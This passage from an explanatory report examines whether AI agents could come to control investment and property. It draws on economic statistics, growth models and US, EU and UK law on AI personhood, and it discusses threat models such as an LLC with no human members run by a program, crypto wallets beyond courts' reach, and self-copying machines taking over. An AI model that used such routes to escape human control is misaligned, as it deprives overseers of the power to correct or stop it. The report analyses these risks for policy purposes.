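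People also still choose most new investment, including investment in AI. Slok's *AI and Financial Stability* (2026) describes pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds paying for data centres that technology companies have decided to build. In his 19 November note in *The Daily Spark*, he estimates that AI investment contributed about 1.3 of the roughly 2 percentage points of American growth over three quarters, before subtracting imported equipment.

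Some of that money circulates among the same companies. Infobae reports Barr's estimate that chip makers and other big suppliers have put over $100 billion into AI laboratories and cloud companies, which use it to buy chips from them. This resembles Alexander's steel and robot companies, except that human executives approve the deals. Barr says customers' money must eventually replace the suppliers' money. So people can create a loop of companies that mostly buy from one another without handing any decisions to AI, and a loop alone doesn't show that they have lost control of it.

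Index funds are a better example of people handing over investment decisions. They buy shares in every company in an index in proportion to its market value, and nobody at the fund judges whether each company deserves the money. Slok says that passive funds like these now hold most of the money in American share funds, and that the ten largest companies make up over 40% of the S&P 500. Savers have accepted this because it is cheap and has worked well. But index funds mostly buy existing shares, and any saver can understand the rule they follow. An agent that decided which factory to build would have much more direct power, and its owner might find its reasons harder to judge.

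### Would the safeguards carry over?

Financial markets are evidence that people can keep ownership even when machines make most of the trades. Programs have traded enormous sums for decades, and the profits still go to people. The owners of trading firms can switch the programs off, and regulators can change the rules. People might keep the profits and these powers in an economy where agents also chose factories, loans and suppliers, but halting that economy would be harder.

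The Chicago exchange could stop the E-mini because all trading in that contract passed through its own computers. Loans and supply contracts don't pass through any single system, so a government that wanted a pause would have to find thousands of companies, some of them in other countries, and get them all to stop. Stopping would also do more harm. Futures trading can stop for five seconds, or even a day, without anyone going hungry, but a supermarket whose agents stop ordering will soon run out of food.

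Exchanges can also reverse mistaken trades fairly easily. They cancelled the one-cent trades because each side could return what it had received. But a bank can't take back a loan after the borrower has spent it on a warehouse, and cancelling a half-built factory wastes the concrete already poured.

The slower pace of these decisions gives people more time to check them. If an agent takes six months to plan a factory, its owners have six months to read the plan, whereas the fund managers in 2010 had minutes. But owners who use the same model to review the plan may miss the mistakes it made in writing it. A bad choice of factory may also take years to show up in the accounts, while a crash in share prices is visible within seconds.

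The most worrying precedent is the second half of the flash crash, when firms switched off their trading programs. Each firm acted prudently, but together they left some shares without buyers. If many companies switched off their purchasing agents after a frightening incident, their suppliers would lose orders at the same time, even if the agents had done nothing wrong. A power to halt all the agents is therefore safer if somebody has planned how trade will continue without them.

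Companies are already trying smaller controls. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that the broker Robinhood keeps an agent's money in a separate account, limits what the agent can do and gives the customer a kill switch. This protects the customer's other savings, but a thousand customers' agents running on the same model could still sell at the same moment. Barr wants banks to verify customers' consent for each specific action. If that meant a person had to approve every transfer, it would be almost impossible for agents to cause a bank run within minutes, but they would also lose most of their usefulness.

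Exchanges adopted their present safeguards after failures. Market-wide halts followed the 1987 crash, and pauses for single shares followed the flash crash of 2010. Learning from failure was reasonable when prices recovered and the factories behind the shares were unharmed. It would do much more harm if agents ran the factories, because their failures could disrupt production directly.

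## Economic statistics and expert forecasts

Unlike a flash crash, a slow transfer of the economy from people to machines would show up over years, in statistics on pay, prices and investment. Korinek ended his September 2018 slides with four developments that he considered consistent with the rise of AI agents:

- the inputs that matter most to machines get dearer, such as programmers and land in Silicon Valley;
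- workers' share of income falls;
- the things machines buy get cheaper relative to the things people buy;
- resources gather in the high-tech sector.

He added that the emergence of such agents "may already be happening" and could set off a race between humans and machines for resources. All four developments are consistent with the theory, but they could also appear in an economy where people own every machine, so how strongly they support the theory depends on what else could explain them.

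### Workers' share of income

The falling labour share is the best documented of these signs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.8% for US nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports 53.0% for the third quarter, also as the lowest on record, so the agency must have revised the second-quarter figure upwards. The 60% that Kulveit and colleagues reported was a share of all GDP, which includes government services, where pay makes up most of the measured output.

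Workers' share depends on two things that the agency publishes separately:

labour share = labour cost per unit of output / price per unit of output

Across all businesses, including farms, labour costs per unit of output rose 1.4% over the year to the second quarter, while prices rose 4.7%. At those rates, a product that sold for $100 a year earlier and cost $54.50 in labour would now sell for $104.70 and cost $55.26 in labour, so labour's share of the price would have fallen from 54.5% to 52.8%.

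Hours worked outside farming rose by 0.2%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, which is faster than the 1.5% rate of 2007 to 2019 but the same as the average since 1947. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, hours would probably be falling and output per hour would be rising unusually fast.

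The latest fall therefore looks more like companies raising prices faster than pay. Profits per unit of output at companies outside finance rose 17.8% in a year. The part of income that doesn't go to workers also includes depreciation and taxes such as tariffs. An AI building boom can raise depreciation even if nobody loses a job, because computers lose value faster than buildings.

AI may still explain some of the longer decline. Minniti and colleagues (2025), cited by Growiec and colleagues, found that AI development lowered the labour share across European regions. But much of the American fall since 2000 came before 2015, years before companies used language models. When a company replaces a clerk with software, the clerk's pay goes to the company's shareholders, the software's supplier or the customers. A falling labour share shows that income is shifting from wage earners to owners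 of capital, but it isn't evidence that AI owns anything.

### What machines buy

Korinek expected some of the machines' inputs to become more expensive but the overall basket of things they buy to become cheaper. This is possible because factories can produce more chips but not more land or experienced engineers.

The basket does seem to be getting cheaper. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, assumes that the price of computing falls by 15% a year, roughly its recent trend. American consumer prices rose about 3.8% in the year to the second quarter. Somebody who lends $100 at 5% can therefore buy about 1% more household goods a year later, but 23.5% more computing. This is what Korinek meant when he wrote that growth would be faster and real interest rates higher for machines than for people.

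Computers have been getting cheaper relative to haircuts and rent for more than half a century, and for most of that time they were not considered customers. This price gap is therefore a poor test of whether AI agents have become customers, unless it widens sharply.

It is harder to tell whether the scarce inputs are becoming more expensive, because no standard index covers them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that no ready-made price index suits AI research, since the price of computing falls rapidly while wages don't. Korinek's examples are also dated. Land in Silicon Valley is expensive partly because local rules limit building. Programmers were scarce in 2018 because machines couldn't write much code. Now that machines can write more of it, programmers' pay might fall even as a machine economy gets closer.

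### Investment that people still approve

Resources are concentrating in high technology. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and that staff at the leading AI companies grows two- to threefold a year.

Slok estimates that AI investment supplied about 1.3 of the roughly 2 percentage points of American growth, which implies that this investment rose by around 1% of GDP in three quarters. Total investment is about a fifth of GDP, so the increase equaled about a twentieth of that total. Part of the increase paid for imported equipment, which adds nothing to American GDP.

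A boom like this adds to growth only while investment keeps rising, so if companies spent the same amount every year, however large, the contribution would drop to zero. To keep adding 1.3 points a year for twenty years, annual AI investment would have to rise by an amount equal to about 26% of GDP, which is more than all American investment today. Consumption would almost certainly have to shrink as a share of the economy, as it does in the steel loop. The present boom could be the start of a machine economy, but railways and the early internet also attracted huge sums for a few years without leading to one.

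For now, human managers approve data centres and human shareholders can object. AI companies pay for much of their expansion with investors' money instead of revenue, so they depend on investors' continued confidence. Neighbours also have some power. Cunningham and colleagues quote figures from The Economist that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years. This is direct evidence that people can still correct this part of the economy, though it is easier to object to a building site than to an agent that rents computers abroad.

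### Little change inside most companies

Most companies report much less effect from AI than the investment figures would lead one to expect. In a survey of over 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues (2026), nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their company's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies about 0.6% fewer workers.

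Growiec and colleagues call the economic effects so far "disappointing" outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They suggest that companies need time to reorganise their work, and that productivity often dips before a new technology raises it. This is plausible, but it makes weak results compatible with almost any forecast. A better argument for larger effects is that some benefits don't appear in company accounts or GDP. When researchers asked people how much money they would accept to give up chatbots, the total was well above what the chatbot companies earn.

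Either way, the executives don't describe an economy moving out of human control. Their answers would be surprising if machines could already do most essential tasks cheaply, since a company that discovered this would have a strong reason to use the machines.

### Does AI progress feed itself?

Slow adoption would matter less if AI systems were improving themselves ever faster. Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which lead to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough to make progress accelerate with no extra researchers or computers. Their condition is

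return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

The first term compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. The paper assumes that both triple every year, which makes this term 1. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. The third term is about 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must roughly triple research effort, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

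To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Evidence from early 2025 didn't show that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9% per point. At 15%, the same 16 points would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people reported it about themselves. Research also needs experiments on computers, so faster engineers don't speed up everything.

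But 9% is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the first eight points added only 1% each, the last eight must have added nearly 18% each, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The results below use different estimates of that progress and keep all other assumptions the same.

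| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. So it's reasonable to conclude that acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining, but that conclusion is fragile. In a note on the website of METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, two of the economists call their estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

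A loop below the threshold still speeds up improvement in algorithms. If the three terms multiply to 0.56, as they do at 9% per point, the model implies that algorithms improve a little more than twice as fast in the long run as they would without the loop. This faster improvement lasts only while somebody keeps supplying more researchers and computers, so people who control the funding can still slow it down.

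Self-improvement might also fail to spread across the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in the rest of the economy. An AI that rapidly got better at designing AI would not necessarily get better at running a mine.

### Tools or agents

Sytsma asked how much economic growth would depend on letting AI act by itself. He compared a "Tool World", where AI only helps human workers, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them and make copies of itself. In Agent World, output is

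Y = K^0.35 × [A × (H + ω × M)]^0.65

K is physical capital, A is technology, H is the number of human workers and M is the number of AI agents. Each agent can do the work of ω people, where ω ranges from 1 to 10. Investment in computers determines M. Some agents do research, which raises A. In Tool World, M is zero, but AI makes human researchers more productive.

Many of these quantities are guesses, so Sytsma ran each world 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045, each time drawing new values from a range.

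| | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean output in 2045, no AI = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 is about 3.6 times Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth account for much of the difference. At the median growth rates, the ratio is only about 1.7. In 2% of the runs, Agent World grew more slowly than Tool World because its agents were inefficient and had too few computers. The results depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing could support and how much of its output society invested in computers.

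Growth barely changed where AI agents made up less than a quarter of researchers. Where they made up at least 90%, the study's figures for the growth advantage by 2045 range from 15 to more than 30 percentage points a year. If that pattern is right, a country that adopted agents cautiously would miss most of the gains, which would put pressure on it to adopt them fully. Sytsma also calculates that having the agents start copying themselves one year earlier would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP.

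The result partly follows from the model's design, as he acknowledges. Tool World can't outgrow its supply of human workers and researchers by much, because the model makes them the bottleneck. In Agent World, agents are perfect substitutes for people, and the model ignores unemployment, political opposition and shortages of electricity.

Sytsma also assumes that Agent World's AI is safe and aligned, meaning it reliably does what people want. He makes this assumption to estimate how large the gains could be, so that governments can weigh them against the risks, and doesn't claim that it will prove true. In his calculation, Tool World would be the better choice if its safety and other benefits were worth more than 1.2 to 2.8 years of current GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk. Anyone who sees a serious chance of catastrophe might think they are worth more than that.

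His most important assumption for the question of control is that people receive what the agents earn. In the model, 35% of output always goes to physical capital and 65% to work, whether people or agents do it. If agents did nine tenths of the work, human wages would be 6.5% of output, and 58.5% would go to whoever collected the agents' pay. Even with total output 3.6 times Tool World's, people would earn only about a third as much in wages as they would in Tool World.

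Sytsma concedes in a footnote that his assumption fails if the returns go mainly to AI systems. By his averages, people as a whole would be better off in Agent World if they received more than 28% of its output, counting income from both wages and property. At the median growth rates, they would need about 60%. A faster-growing economy could therefore leave people poorer than a slower one if agents kept enough of the income.

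### What forecasters expect

Official forecasters expect something much closer to Tool World. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, projected in 2025 that American growth would slow from 2.1% that year to 1.5% in 2045. Sytsma reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points to annual growth over a decade, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic has suggested human-level AI could bring growth of about 5% a year. An economy growing at 5% doubles in 14 years, which would be exceptionally fast for a rich country but far below the steel loop's 20%.

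Forecasts of AI progress vary just as widely. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, participants estimated the chance that the growth rate of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In May 2026, Clark estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. He helps to run an AI company, so he has better information than most people but also a stake in the answer.

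Forecasts of the labour share depend mainly on whether the forecaster expects full automation. Growiec and colleagues expect the share to fall steeply once AI can do every essential task, but their model doesn't predict when that will happen. Their forecast is therefore compatible with the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which executives expected no such fall within three years.

### The missing statistic

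The most direct evidence would be the AI ownership share, the fraction of all capital that AI agents themselves own. No statistical agency appears to publish it. Payments from agents' wallets are no substitute, because they measure spending, and the money usually belongs to someone else.

The Federal Reserve's accounts of American wealth divide it among households, companies, governments, foreigners and a few other groups. They have no category for AI, so an agent's holdings would have to appear in an existing one, for example as the assets of a company or trust that the agent ran. Some might count as household wealth, because the Federal Reserve estimates many household assets by subtracting every other group's holdings from the total. The official figures could therefore show people owning assets that no person controlled.

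Economists already solve a similar problem for foreign owners. Ireland's GDP greatly overstates what Irish people earn because it includes large profits that belong to foreign companies, so statisticians also publish measures of national income that exclude those profits. Growiec and colleagues treat income kept by autonomous AI like income sent abroad, so the same adjustment would work for AI agents. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 50 is wages, 40 is income from physical capital and 10 is payment for AI services. If agents own 5% of the capital and keep 20% of the payments for AI services, they receive 2 from each source, or 4 in total, which leaves 96 for people.

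The subtraction is easy, but statisticians would first have to find the agents' assets. Many countries already require companies to name the people who ultimately own them, so companies that could name nobody would be an obvious place to start. That would miss an agent that kept its money in a digital wallet or used a human front man. It would also miss a human investor who legally owns everything but lets an agent make every decision. To find that kind of control, statisticians would have to ask companies how much of their investment spending last year was decided by a person.

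## Law: can an AI own property?

Only a legal person can own property, and AI systems are not legal persons under current US law, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains. The definition of "person" that applies across federal statutes covers human beings and bodies such as companies and partnerships. Any money an AI agent earned would normally belong to whoever ran the agent, just as a vending machine's takings belong to the machine's owner.

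Sometimes there is no owner. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture he said his AI had made by itself. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025, partly because copyright first belongs to the author and a machine can't own property. A few months earlier, another appeals court ruled on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Part of it ran on programs that nobody could change or remove any longer. The court decided that these programs weren't property because nobody could own them, so the US Treasury couldn't block them under its power to block foreigners' property.

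The European Union has no law that lets an AI own anything. The EU treaties leave property law to the member states, none of which treats AI systems as persons. The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the people, companies and public bodies that supply or use AI. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they caused. The Commission never proposed this, and by 2020 the Parliament wanted the law to make clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

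In Britain, Thaler applied for patents that named his AI as the inventor, and claimed the inventions were his because he owned the machine. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in 2023. It held that an inventor must be a human being, and that owning a machine doesn't by itself give anyone the right to patent what it devises. So people don't automatically own what their AI produces.

None of these rules depends on whether AI systems are conscious. Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that under the dominant theory, a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties, which already includes companies, towns and ships. Under the main rival theory, personhood is a bundle of separate powers and liabilities, so a legislature could make an AI liable for damage without letting it vote, or let it own a bank account but not land.

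### State bans

Legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills since 2022 to rule out AI personhood, according to AI Frontiers, and four states have enacted them.

| State | Bill | What it provides about AI | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | HB 720 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | HB 1361 | "Person" in the state code does not include AI | Law since 2023 |
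| Utah | HB 249 | Government bodies may not grant or recognise AI personhood | In force since May 2024, challenged in court |
| Tennessee | SB 837 / HB 849 | "Person" in the state code does not include AI, algorithms, software or machines | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | No personhood for AI | Passed the House, then stalled |
| Ohio | HB 469 | No personhood, property or company office for AI | Stalled in committee |
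| Missouri | HB 1769 and HB 2286 | No personhood for AI | Not among the four enacted |
| Wisconsin | AB 959 | No legal rights or duties for AI, including marriage | Not among the four enacted |

Two of the four laws that AI Frontiers describes as bans on AI personhood only define the word "person". North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* excludes AI from the state code's definition, and Tennessee's law does the same, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). Liebman notes that North Dakota's definition doesn't forbid anyone to grant AI personhood. The bill originally prohibited this and would also have denied personhood to corporations, but legislators amended it.

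Idaho and Utah have banned legal personhood for AI. LegiScan's *ID H0720* (2022) records that Idaho's governor signed the first such ban on 31 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars government bodies from recognising legal personhood in eleven categories, including AI, weather, plants and astronomical objects. The list is so broad because the early bills were mostly a response to campaigns for the rights of animals and rivers. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Washington, South Carolina and Missouri had copied Utah's categories. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that Utah's law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

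Even the strict laws mainly restrain judges, who might otherwise have recognised an AI as a person when deciding a case. A legislature could repeal these laws with an ordinary vote.

Ohio's bill deals most directly with ownership. The online commentary *Ohio House Bill 469* quotes a clause under which AI systems could not count as entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property". Another clause would assign an AI's assets to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". Suppose a hobbyist runs an agent that a start-up built on OpenAI's model, and the agent earns $10,000. The hobbyist, the start-up and OpenAI could all claim the money under that clause.

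The sponsor of the Ohio bill, Thaddeus Claggett, said he wants to keep AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions, according to WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026). He also chairs the committee that has the bill. In November he said that none of the committee's AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action after 21 April.

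### A company with nobody in it

An AI that can't be a legal person might still control one. In 2014 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern described how somebody could arrange this with an ordinary limited liability company, or LLC, the usual American form for a small business:

1. A founder sets up the company and is its only member, which means its only owner.
2. The founder signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides.
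3. The company receives some money and the rights to the program.
4. The founder resigns, leaving the company with no members.

The company still exists, so it can own property, sign contracts and sue. The program owns nothing, but nobody has the authority to overrule it. None of the four state laws clearly prevents this, because the legal person is the company. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) expressly preserves the status of companies that the state recognised before July 2022. Linda Halsey, in an article Liebman cites, argues that Idaho should repeal its ban because the ban conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" run by AI.

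Bayern's company could fail at the fourth step. In many states, an LLC dissolves if it has had no members for 90 days. Bayern thought that some states would let the operating agreement override this rule, but other lawyers doubted that a court would agree. He also suggested using two companies, each the only member of the other. If each company holds all of the other, the earlier equation for people's stake under circular ownership, x = 0.1 + 0.9x, becomes

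x = x

which is true for any stake at all, so the arithmetic no longer identifies a human owner. A judge would have to decide whether anybody had the right to complain about how the companies behaved.

In 2018 Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, argued that states would do little to stop companies like these. States and countries earn fees by registering companies and compete for the business, so they have little reason to check who, or what, is in charge. A ban in one state may not help much, because American courts normally apply the law of the state where a company is registered to questions about how it is run. The commentary on Ohio's bill raises the question of what would happen to a company from a state that lets AI systems hold office.

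Ordinary corporations are harder to run without people. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a human being, and a British company must have at least one human director. A director who signs whatever the program proposes would technically satisfy these rules. But directors have legal duties and shareholders can sue them, so a careful one would want to read the proposals first.

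Companies also need bank accounts, and a bank normally asks who controls the company before opening one. This check may be a bigger obstacle than company law. An AI-run company could keep its money in cryptocurrency instead, though it would then struggle to pay taxes, rent or wages.

### Trusts and organisations run by code

In a trust, one person holds title to property and must use it for somebody else's benefit. An AI can't be the trustee or the beneficiary, because both must be legal persons. But some trusts have a purpose instead of a beneficiary. Many American states let people leave money for the care of a pet, with a human trustee to spend it and another human to check on the trustee. Somebody might similarly leave money to keep a program running. A pet trust ends when the animal dies, but a program could keep running indefinitely. A model law that many states have adopted limits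 non-charitable purpose trusts to 21 years, though a few states allow them to last forever.

An AI that relies on a trust is vulnerable to its trustee. If the trustee stopped paying for the program's computers, the program couldn't sue, and somebody would have to go to court on its behalf. A charitable foundation has human board members, and a public official can ask a court to remove them. Xu, who wants agents to be independent, objects that shell companies and trusts leave them dependent on human directors or beneficiaries, but that dependence is an advantage for people who want to keep control.

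Xu prefers organisations that run on a blockchain. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, programs hold the money and carry out decisions, usually after a vote in which each digital token counts once. Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021. A DAO that doesn't register may count as a partnership, which can make its members personally liable for its debts. An agent that held most of the tokens could decide how the organisation spent its money, even if no court recognised the agent as a member.

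Courts can penalise some of these organisations. In 2023 a federal court in California ruled that Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform, was an association that the CFTC could sue. The court imposed a penalty of about $644,000 and ordered the organisation to take down its website. But a court order doesn't by itself remove a program from a blockchain. The people who run the blockchain have to cooperate, and they occasionally have. After a thief took about $50 million from an early DAO in 2016, most of the people running the Ethereum blockchain adopted a change to its records that returned the money.

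In the simplest arrangement, there is no legal owner and the agent just holds the key to a crypto wallet. It can then hire another agent through a program that holds the payment and releases it when the second agent submits proof that it has done the job. Xu describes the program as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court in one. This works well for a calculation whose answer another computer can check, but not for a roof repair, because the program can't check whether the roof still leaks.

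An agent also can't own land this way. It could pay a million dollars for a warehouse, but only a legal person can hold the title, and the police will remove the agent's robots if the titleholder asks. The agent could pay a human to hold the title, but the human could keep the warehouse, and the agent couldn't sue.

### Older owners that never died

The law has dealt before with owners that, like AI agents, have no natural lifespan. In medieval England, when a landholder died, his heir had to pay the lord a fee, and if the heir was a child, the lord could take the income from the land until the child grew up. A monastery did not die, so lords permanently lost these payments on any land it acquired. The Statute of Mortmain ("dead hand") of 1279 therefore prohibited religious bodies from acquiring land.

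The king sold exemptions from the prohibition, and donors got around it by giving land to friends, who held the title while the monks received the income. In 1391, Parliament extended the law to these arrangements, and to towns and guilds, which, like monasteries, didn't die. The prohibition is probably the closest precedent for a ban on AI ownership. Within about a century, donors and their lawyers had separated title from benefit, so a law that covered only title was no longer enough.

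The rule against perpetuities, which English judges developed from 1682, limits how long dead people can control property. A gift that depends on a future event is void if the event could happen more than 21 years after the death of everyone who was alive when the gift took effect. Leaving a house to "the first of my descendants to walk on Mars" would fail, because that might not happen for 300 years. The rule wouldn't limit how long an AI-run company could own a factory outright, because such ownership doesn't depend on a future event. The rule has weakened even for trusts. South Dakota abolished it in 1983, and other states followed, partly to attract trust business.

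In 1800, Parliament passed an act that limited most accumulation of income in trusts to 21 years or one lifetime. It was responding to the will of Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797 and left about £600,000 to trustees, with instructions to reinvest all the income until all his sons and their male descendants alive at his death had died. That took until 1856. At 5% a year, the fund would have grown to nearly £11 million by then, and his contemporaries feared much larger sums. The act came too late to apply to Thellusson's own will, but lawsuits and poor management consumed most of the growth.

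English law still limits charities to 21 years of accumulating income in most cases, but private trusts have been free of the limit since 2010. Alexander's self-running mathematics charity would therefore face a restriction in England that a private fortune of the same size would not. Neither the old act nor the new one applies to a company that keeps its profits. Many American states used to limit how long a company could exist and how much it could own, but they dropped most of these limits as they competed for companies.

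### The case for letting AIs own things

Salib and Goldstein think today's law puts people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, and they argue that trade could get both out of it. The numbers below are made up to illustrate their argument.

| | Without trade | With trade worth 2 to each side |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side attacks | 3 each | 5 each |
| One side attacks | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the victim |
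| Both sides attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whether the other side is peaceful (it gets 4 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). With trade, a side that attacks a peaceful partner gets 4 instead of 5. Trade on this scale needs property and contract rights, because an AI that can't keep its pay or enforce a bargain has little reason to work or make bargains.

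Trade makes peace stable in this example but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. Peace alone gives a side 3 and a surprise attack gives it 4, so peace is stable only while trade adds more than 1. If AIs stopped needing anything from people, the payoffs in the second column would return to those in the first.

Ownership would also give courts something to take away from AI agents, as Milei argued for AI companies. Courts can fine companies even though companies aren't conscious, and AI Frontiers suggests that an agent with goals would want to keep its money and its access to computing. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that penalizing an agent this way would require it to have assets in its own name, within a court's reach. The paper also discusses the alternative of making a registered person or company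 accountable for everything an agent does. But the law rarely holds people liable for harm they couldn't foresee, and someone who tells an agent to make a million dollars may not foresee much of what it does.

But a fine can take only what the agent has. If an agent with $5,000 causes $1 million of damage, its victims can recover at most half a percent of their loss. A company that wanted to avoid liability could run its riskiest work through a thousand agents with $5,000 each. Lawmakers could require insurance or keep the company liable as well, but then the agent's own property would matter less to the victims.

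### Would they end up owning everything?

Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to answer the objection that capable AIs with property rights would eventually own almost everything. Under this principle, hiring somebody worse at a job than you are can make sense if your own time is worth more elsewhere. They imagine an AI that is better than people at every task and whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It might still hire people to maintain its servers, so that its chips could keep looking for primes, in exchange for something it can easily make, such as a vaccine.

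Suppose the AI could do a maintenance job in one hour of chip time, while a person needs ten hours, and the AI values an hour of chip time spent searching for primes at $100. It would then pay the person up to $10 an hour to do the job. But if it can rent another chip for $5 an hour, it will pay at most 50 cents an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage, but can't live on that wage. Critics of Salib and Goldstein make this point when they say that AIs, unlike human workers, can be manufactured on demand.

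Salib and Goldstein admit there are no guarantees. They think the outcome depends on what AIs run short of and whether people need the same thing. People might be doomed if the cheapest energy came from covering the Earth with solar panels, but they might do well for a long time if power stations in space were almost as cheap.

The larger problem is that comparative advantage concerns who works, which doesn't answer the objection about ownership. An AI could employ every person on Earth and still end up with nearly all the capital, depending on returns and saving. Salib and Goldstein seem willing to accept that, because they are defending people's safety and living standards rather than their share of the economy. They compare people to South Korea, which grew rich by trading with the much richer United States, and suggest that a tiny share of an enormous economy could still make people very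 wealthy.

### What a ban on title can do

Suppose agents already control a great deal of money through wallets that only they can use. A court could rule that an agent's coins belong to its developer, but the developer couldn't spend them without the key. AI Frontiers lists the accumulation of wealth among the risks of personhood, but acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth without any legal status. Agents that can't legally own anything also have more reason to keep their money where courts won't find it.

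A ban would still limit what agents could do with the money. Hadfield and Koh mention that in ancient Athens only citizens could own land. Resident foreigners grew rich there as traders and bankers, but a foreign banker had trouble lending against land, because he couldn't take it if the borrower didn't pay. An agent with a wallet would be in much the same position. It could buy data and computing time, but it would need a legal person to hold the title to a mine, a power station or a factory, the kinds of assets that make up almost all of Alexander's steel loop.

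A ban on AI ownership also makes it simpler for a government to take back property that agents control, because it has to deal only with human claims. When Circle freezes the coins in an agent's wallet, for instance, the agent has no right of its own to get them back. If agents had title, a government that wanted to take their property might have to compensate them or prove in court that they had broken the law, as it does with human owners.

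None of this gives decisions back to people who have stopped making them. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines copy themselves faster than they should, and people can't reliably tell them from the others. In every stable outcome, the fast-copying machines take over and human consumption falls to zero. This happens because people can't reliably tell the machines apart, so a rule about who may own property wouldn't obviously prevent it.

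The largest gap in the state bans is the ordinary company. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) reports that sponsors of the state's law cited AI-powered robots that had become chief executives. Yet AI Frontiers notes that the state bans don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a company. A company with human shareholders can therefore own the mine, the power station and the factory, and let an agent decide what to do with them.

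## Policy proposals and what each would prevent

A ban on AI ownership would keep legal ownership with people, but an agent can run a company for human shareholders without owning it. Other proposals would change who receives the income, what agents may decide, or how quickly people can stop them. Most would prevent one kind of loss and do little about the others. For example, a country could pay every citizen a generous income from AI profits and still have no way to shut down the AI companies.

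### Keeping a share of the wealth

In his September 2018 slides, Korinek listed three options, each in one line, for people who have to compete with machines for scarce resources. Governments could pay everyone a subsistence income, reserve some property for humans, or steer technological progress. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) put inequality and income distribution first among eight challenges. Most of the detailed proposals since then concern money.

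A subsistence income would keep people alive without preserving their share of output. If it costs a quarter of output at first and the amount stays fixed while output doubles five times, which takes the steel loop 19 years, it will then cost less than 1% of output. Growiec and colleagues therefore discuss tying such payments to total output or to the stock of capital, though they expect owners of capital to lobby for slower increases.

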